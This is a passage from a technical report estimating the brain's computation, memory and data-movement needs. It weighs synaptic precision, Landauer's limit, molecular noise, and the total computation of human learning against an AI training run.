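Real chips gain less from low precision than this model predicts. Counting the implied leading 1, a BF16 multiplication uses 8-bit mantissas and an FP4 multiplication 2-bit ones, so the model counts them as 64 and 4 units of work, a 16-fold difference. Yet NVIDIA's recent chips run FP4 matrix products only four to six times as fast as BF16 ones. Peak speed is an indirect measure, because it depends on how the designers divided up the chip. Still, the smaller speedup makes sense if much of the hardware sums results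 and moves data, since the hardware needed for those tasks shrinks more slowly as the number of bits falls. Floating-point addition also takes more work than in the model, because the circuit must first line up two numbers with different exponents. The factor of three for accumulating on every spike is therefore only a rough guide.

### Whether a synapse could afford fine arithmetic

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second at that minimum. Carlsmith converts this into a limit of about 10^21 8-bit operations per second for an ideal digital computer, or 10^19 with current designs for multiplication circuits.

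At 10^14 spikes per second, the same energy would be enough for almost 70 million bit erasures per spike. Overwriting a 32-bit number at each spike would use a negligible part of that. The physical minimum therefore doesn't rule out storing a high-precision value at every synapse, although real cells need far more energy than the minimum.

Noise is a more serious obstacle if a synapse represents a quantity by a number of molecules. A count of N independent molecules typically fluctuates by about √N, so the relative error is 1/√N. To tell 2^b levels apart, this error has to be about 1/2^b or smaller, which requires

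N ≈ 4^b

That is about 1,000 molecules for 5 bits, 65,000 for 8 bits and 4 billion for 16 bits. The forum comment *So true 8-bit equivalent analog multiplication requires about 100k carriers/switches* gives a similar figure for analog circuits, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as charge. Its author recalls from earlier papers that analog circuits use less energy than digital ones below about 8 bits and more above that. This recollection is weak evidence for the exact crossover point, but the steep rise in resources needed for higher precision follows from the noise.

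The few tens of CaMKII molecules at a synapse therefore could not serve as a 16-bit accumulator. A synapse that used several coarse variables or random jumps would not need a single very precise quantity, which is the resource-intensive part.

### Memory for 10^14 synapses

Higher precision takes more memory even if the synapses rarely update, because each value has to be stored at full precision between updates. The table applies storage schemes from earlier in the report to 10^14 synapses. For 10^15, all the figures would be ten times as large.

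| What each synapse stores | Bits | Total in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One of 26 strengths | 5 | 63 |
| Benna and Fusi's compact counter | 21 | 263 |
| An FP32 weight | 32 | 400 |
| 12 hidden variables with 35 levels each | 62 | 775 |
| An FP32 weight and Adam's two averages | 96 | 1,200 |

The finer schemes take 4 to 19 times as much memory as the 5-bit strengths. If synapses instead change in random jumps, 63 terabytes may be enough.

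Nobody knows how much information a synapse or a neuron stores. Pearlmutter expects a synapse to store very little, while Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that no argument for a limit on the information in a neuron had convinced him.

A computer also has to move these numbers between memory and processor. Reading one 5-bit strength for each of 10^14 spikes per second means moving 63 terabytes per second. If one also counts writing back the changed 5-bit strength at every spike, the traffic doubles to 125 terabytes per second. If the computer instead reads and rewrites a separate 32-bit number at each spike, in addition to reading the strength, the traffic rises to about 860 terabytes per second, 14 times the amount for the forward pass alone. If it updates that number on one spike in 100, the traffic is 13% higher than for the forward pass alone.

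Memory and data movement may therefore be a larger problem than arithmetic for a computer that simulates a brain. Carlsmith notes that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck. Storing all the synaptic weights of one simulated brain would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so Eugene Izhikevich had the computer regenerate the connections at every time step. This works only while learning doesn't change the connections, because a fixed procedure can't regenerate learned weights. The brain avoids much of this data movement because its memory and computation are in the same place.

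### Performing a task and learning one

A machine built to perform a task a person has already learned, such as reading or tying shoes, doesn't have to repeat the learning. Estimates based on the retina, on trained vision networks, or on one FLOP each time a spike passes through a synapse are about this kind of performance. They should still include short-term plasticity if the task depends on it, since it may help people hold information in mind for a few seconds. They can leave out lasting changes to synapses and any more precise information stored behind the synapses' present strengths.

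Performing tasks might even take much less computation than a count of every synapse suggests. Marblestone suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may have so many neurons and synapses because having many makes it more likely to find a good solution while it learns. If so, a system that starts with the solution could be smaller.

A machine that learns as a person does needs more. Carlsmith's full budget and Sarpeshkar's estimate suit this goal because they include the changes that occur while the brain works. The machine also could not get its synaptic strengths from the genome, which can provide general rules for wiring the brain but is too small to hold a separate value for each synapse. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the genome can encode at most about 1 gigabyte, and 10^14 strengths at 5 bits each take more than 60,000 times as much.

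All of a person's learning corresponds to a training run, not to a trained model answering a question. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, and multiplying the FLOP/s figures by this time gives the following totals.

| Case | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Brain at one FLOP per spike, no learning | 10^23 |
| The same, with a 4-FLOP update on every spike | 5 × 10^23 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 |
| The first case, with a 4-FLOP update every millisecond | 4 × 10^26 |
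| Training Nemotron 3 Ultra | 7 × 10^24 |

The rate of 10^15 FLOP/s is Carlsmith's median estimate for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. At that rate, 30 years of a person's life take about a seventh as much computation as training Nemotron 3 Ultra. With learning updates every millisecond, the same 30 years take almost 60 times as much as the training run, so which is larger depends on how much computation learning takes.

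The comparison leaves out the structure that evolution gave the brain before it began learning. It also counts all FLOP equally, although Ultra did most of its matrix products in 4 bits and nobody has shown what precision the brain's learning would need. Even so, it is fairer than comparing a working brain's FLOP/s with a training run's total FLOP, which mixes a rate with a total and inference with learning.

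### How much the precision of learning changes the total

There is a good case that precision hardly matters for the FLOP/s estimates. Carlsmith's range runs from 10^13 to 10^17, a factor of 10,000, so tripling the computation counted for each spike would make little difference. If lasting changes happen on one spike in 100 or fewer, a 32-bit accumulator adds only about 2% in the simple hardware model. Batching reduces the computation spent on weight updates in artificial networks for a similar reason, and synapses that accumulate small changes before making them permanent would have some of the same advantage.

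Precision could matter a lot if synapses did fine calculations all the time. With 32-bit multiplications and an update every millisecond, learning would take almost 200,000 times as much computation as the 4-bit forward pass in the same model. Most of this comes from updating so often, which would take 5,000 times as much computation as the forward pass even with 4-bit multiplications. The higher precision adds the remaining factor of about 39. This extreme is unlikely, because noisy molecules would have trouble implementing such exact arithmetic and simulated synapses learn with much coarser signals.

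Precision more plausibly matters through memory. A hidden store of 20 to 60 bits per synapse would increase the memory 4 to 12 times, however rarely the synapse updates, and a FLOP count would not include it. Noise could also matter, because a brain that has no high-precision store and relies on random jumps in synaptic strength may need more synapses, or more experience, to learn the same thing. An estimate based on the number of real synapses already includes any extra ones the brain uses to compensate. An estimate scaled up from a trained artificial network may not, because that network learned with a high-precision store and then ran without it.
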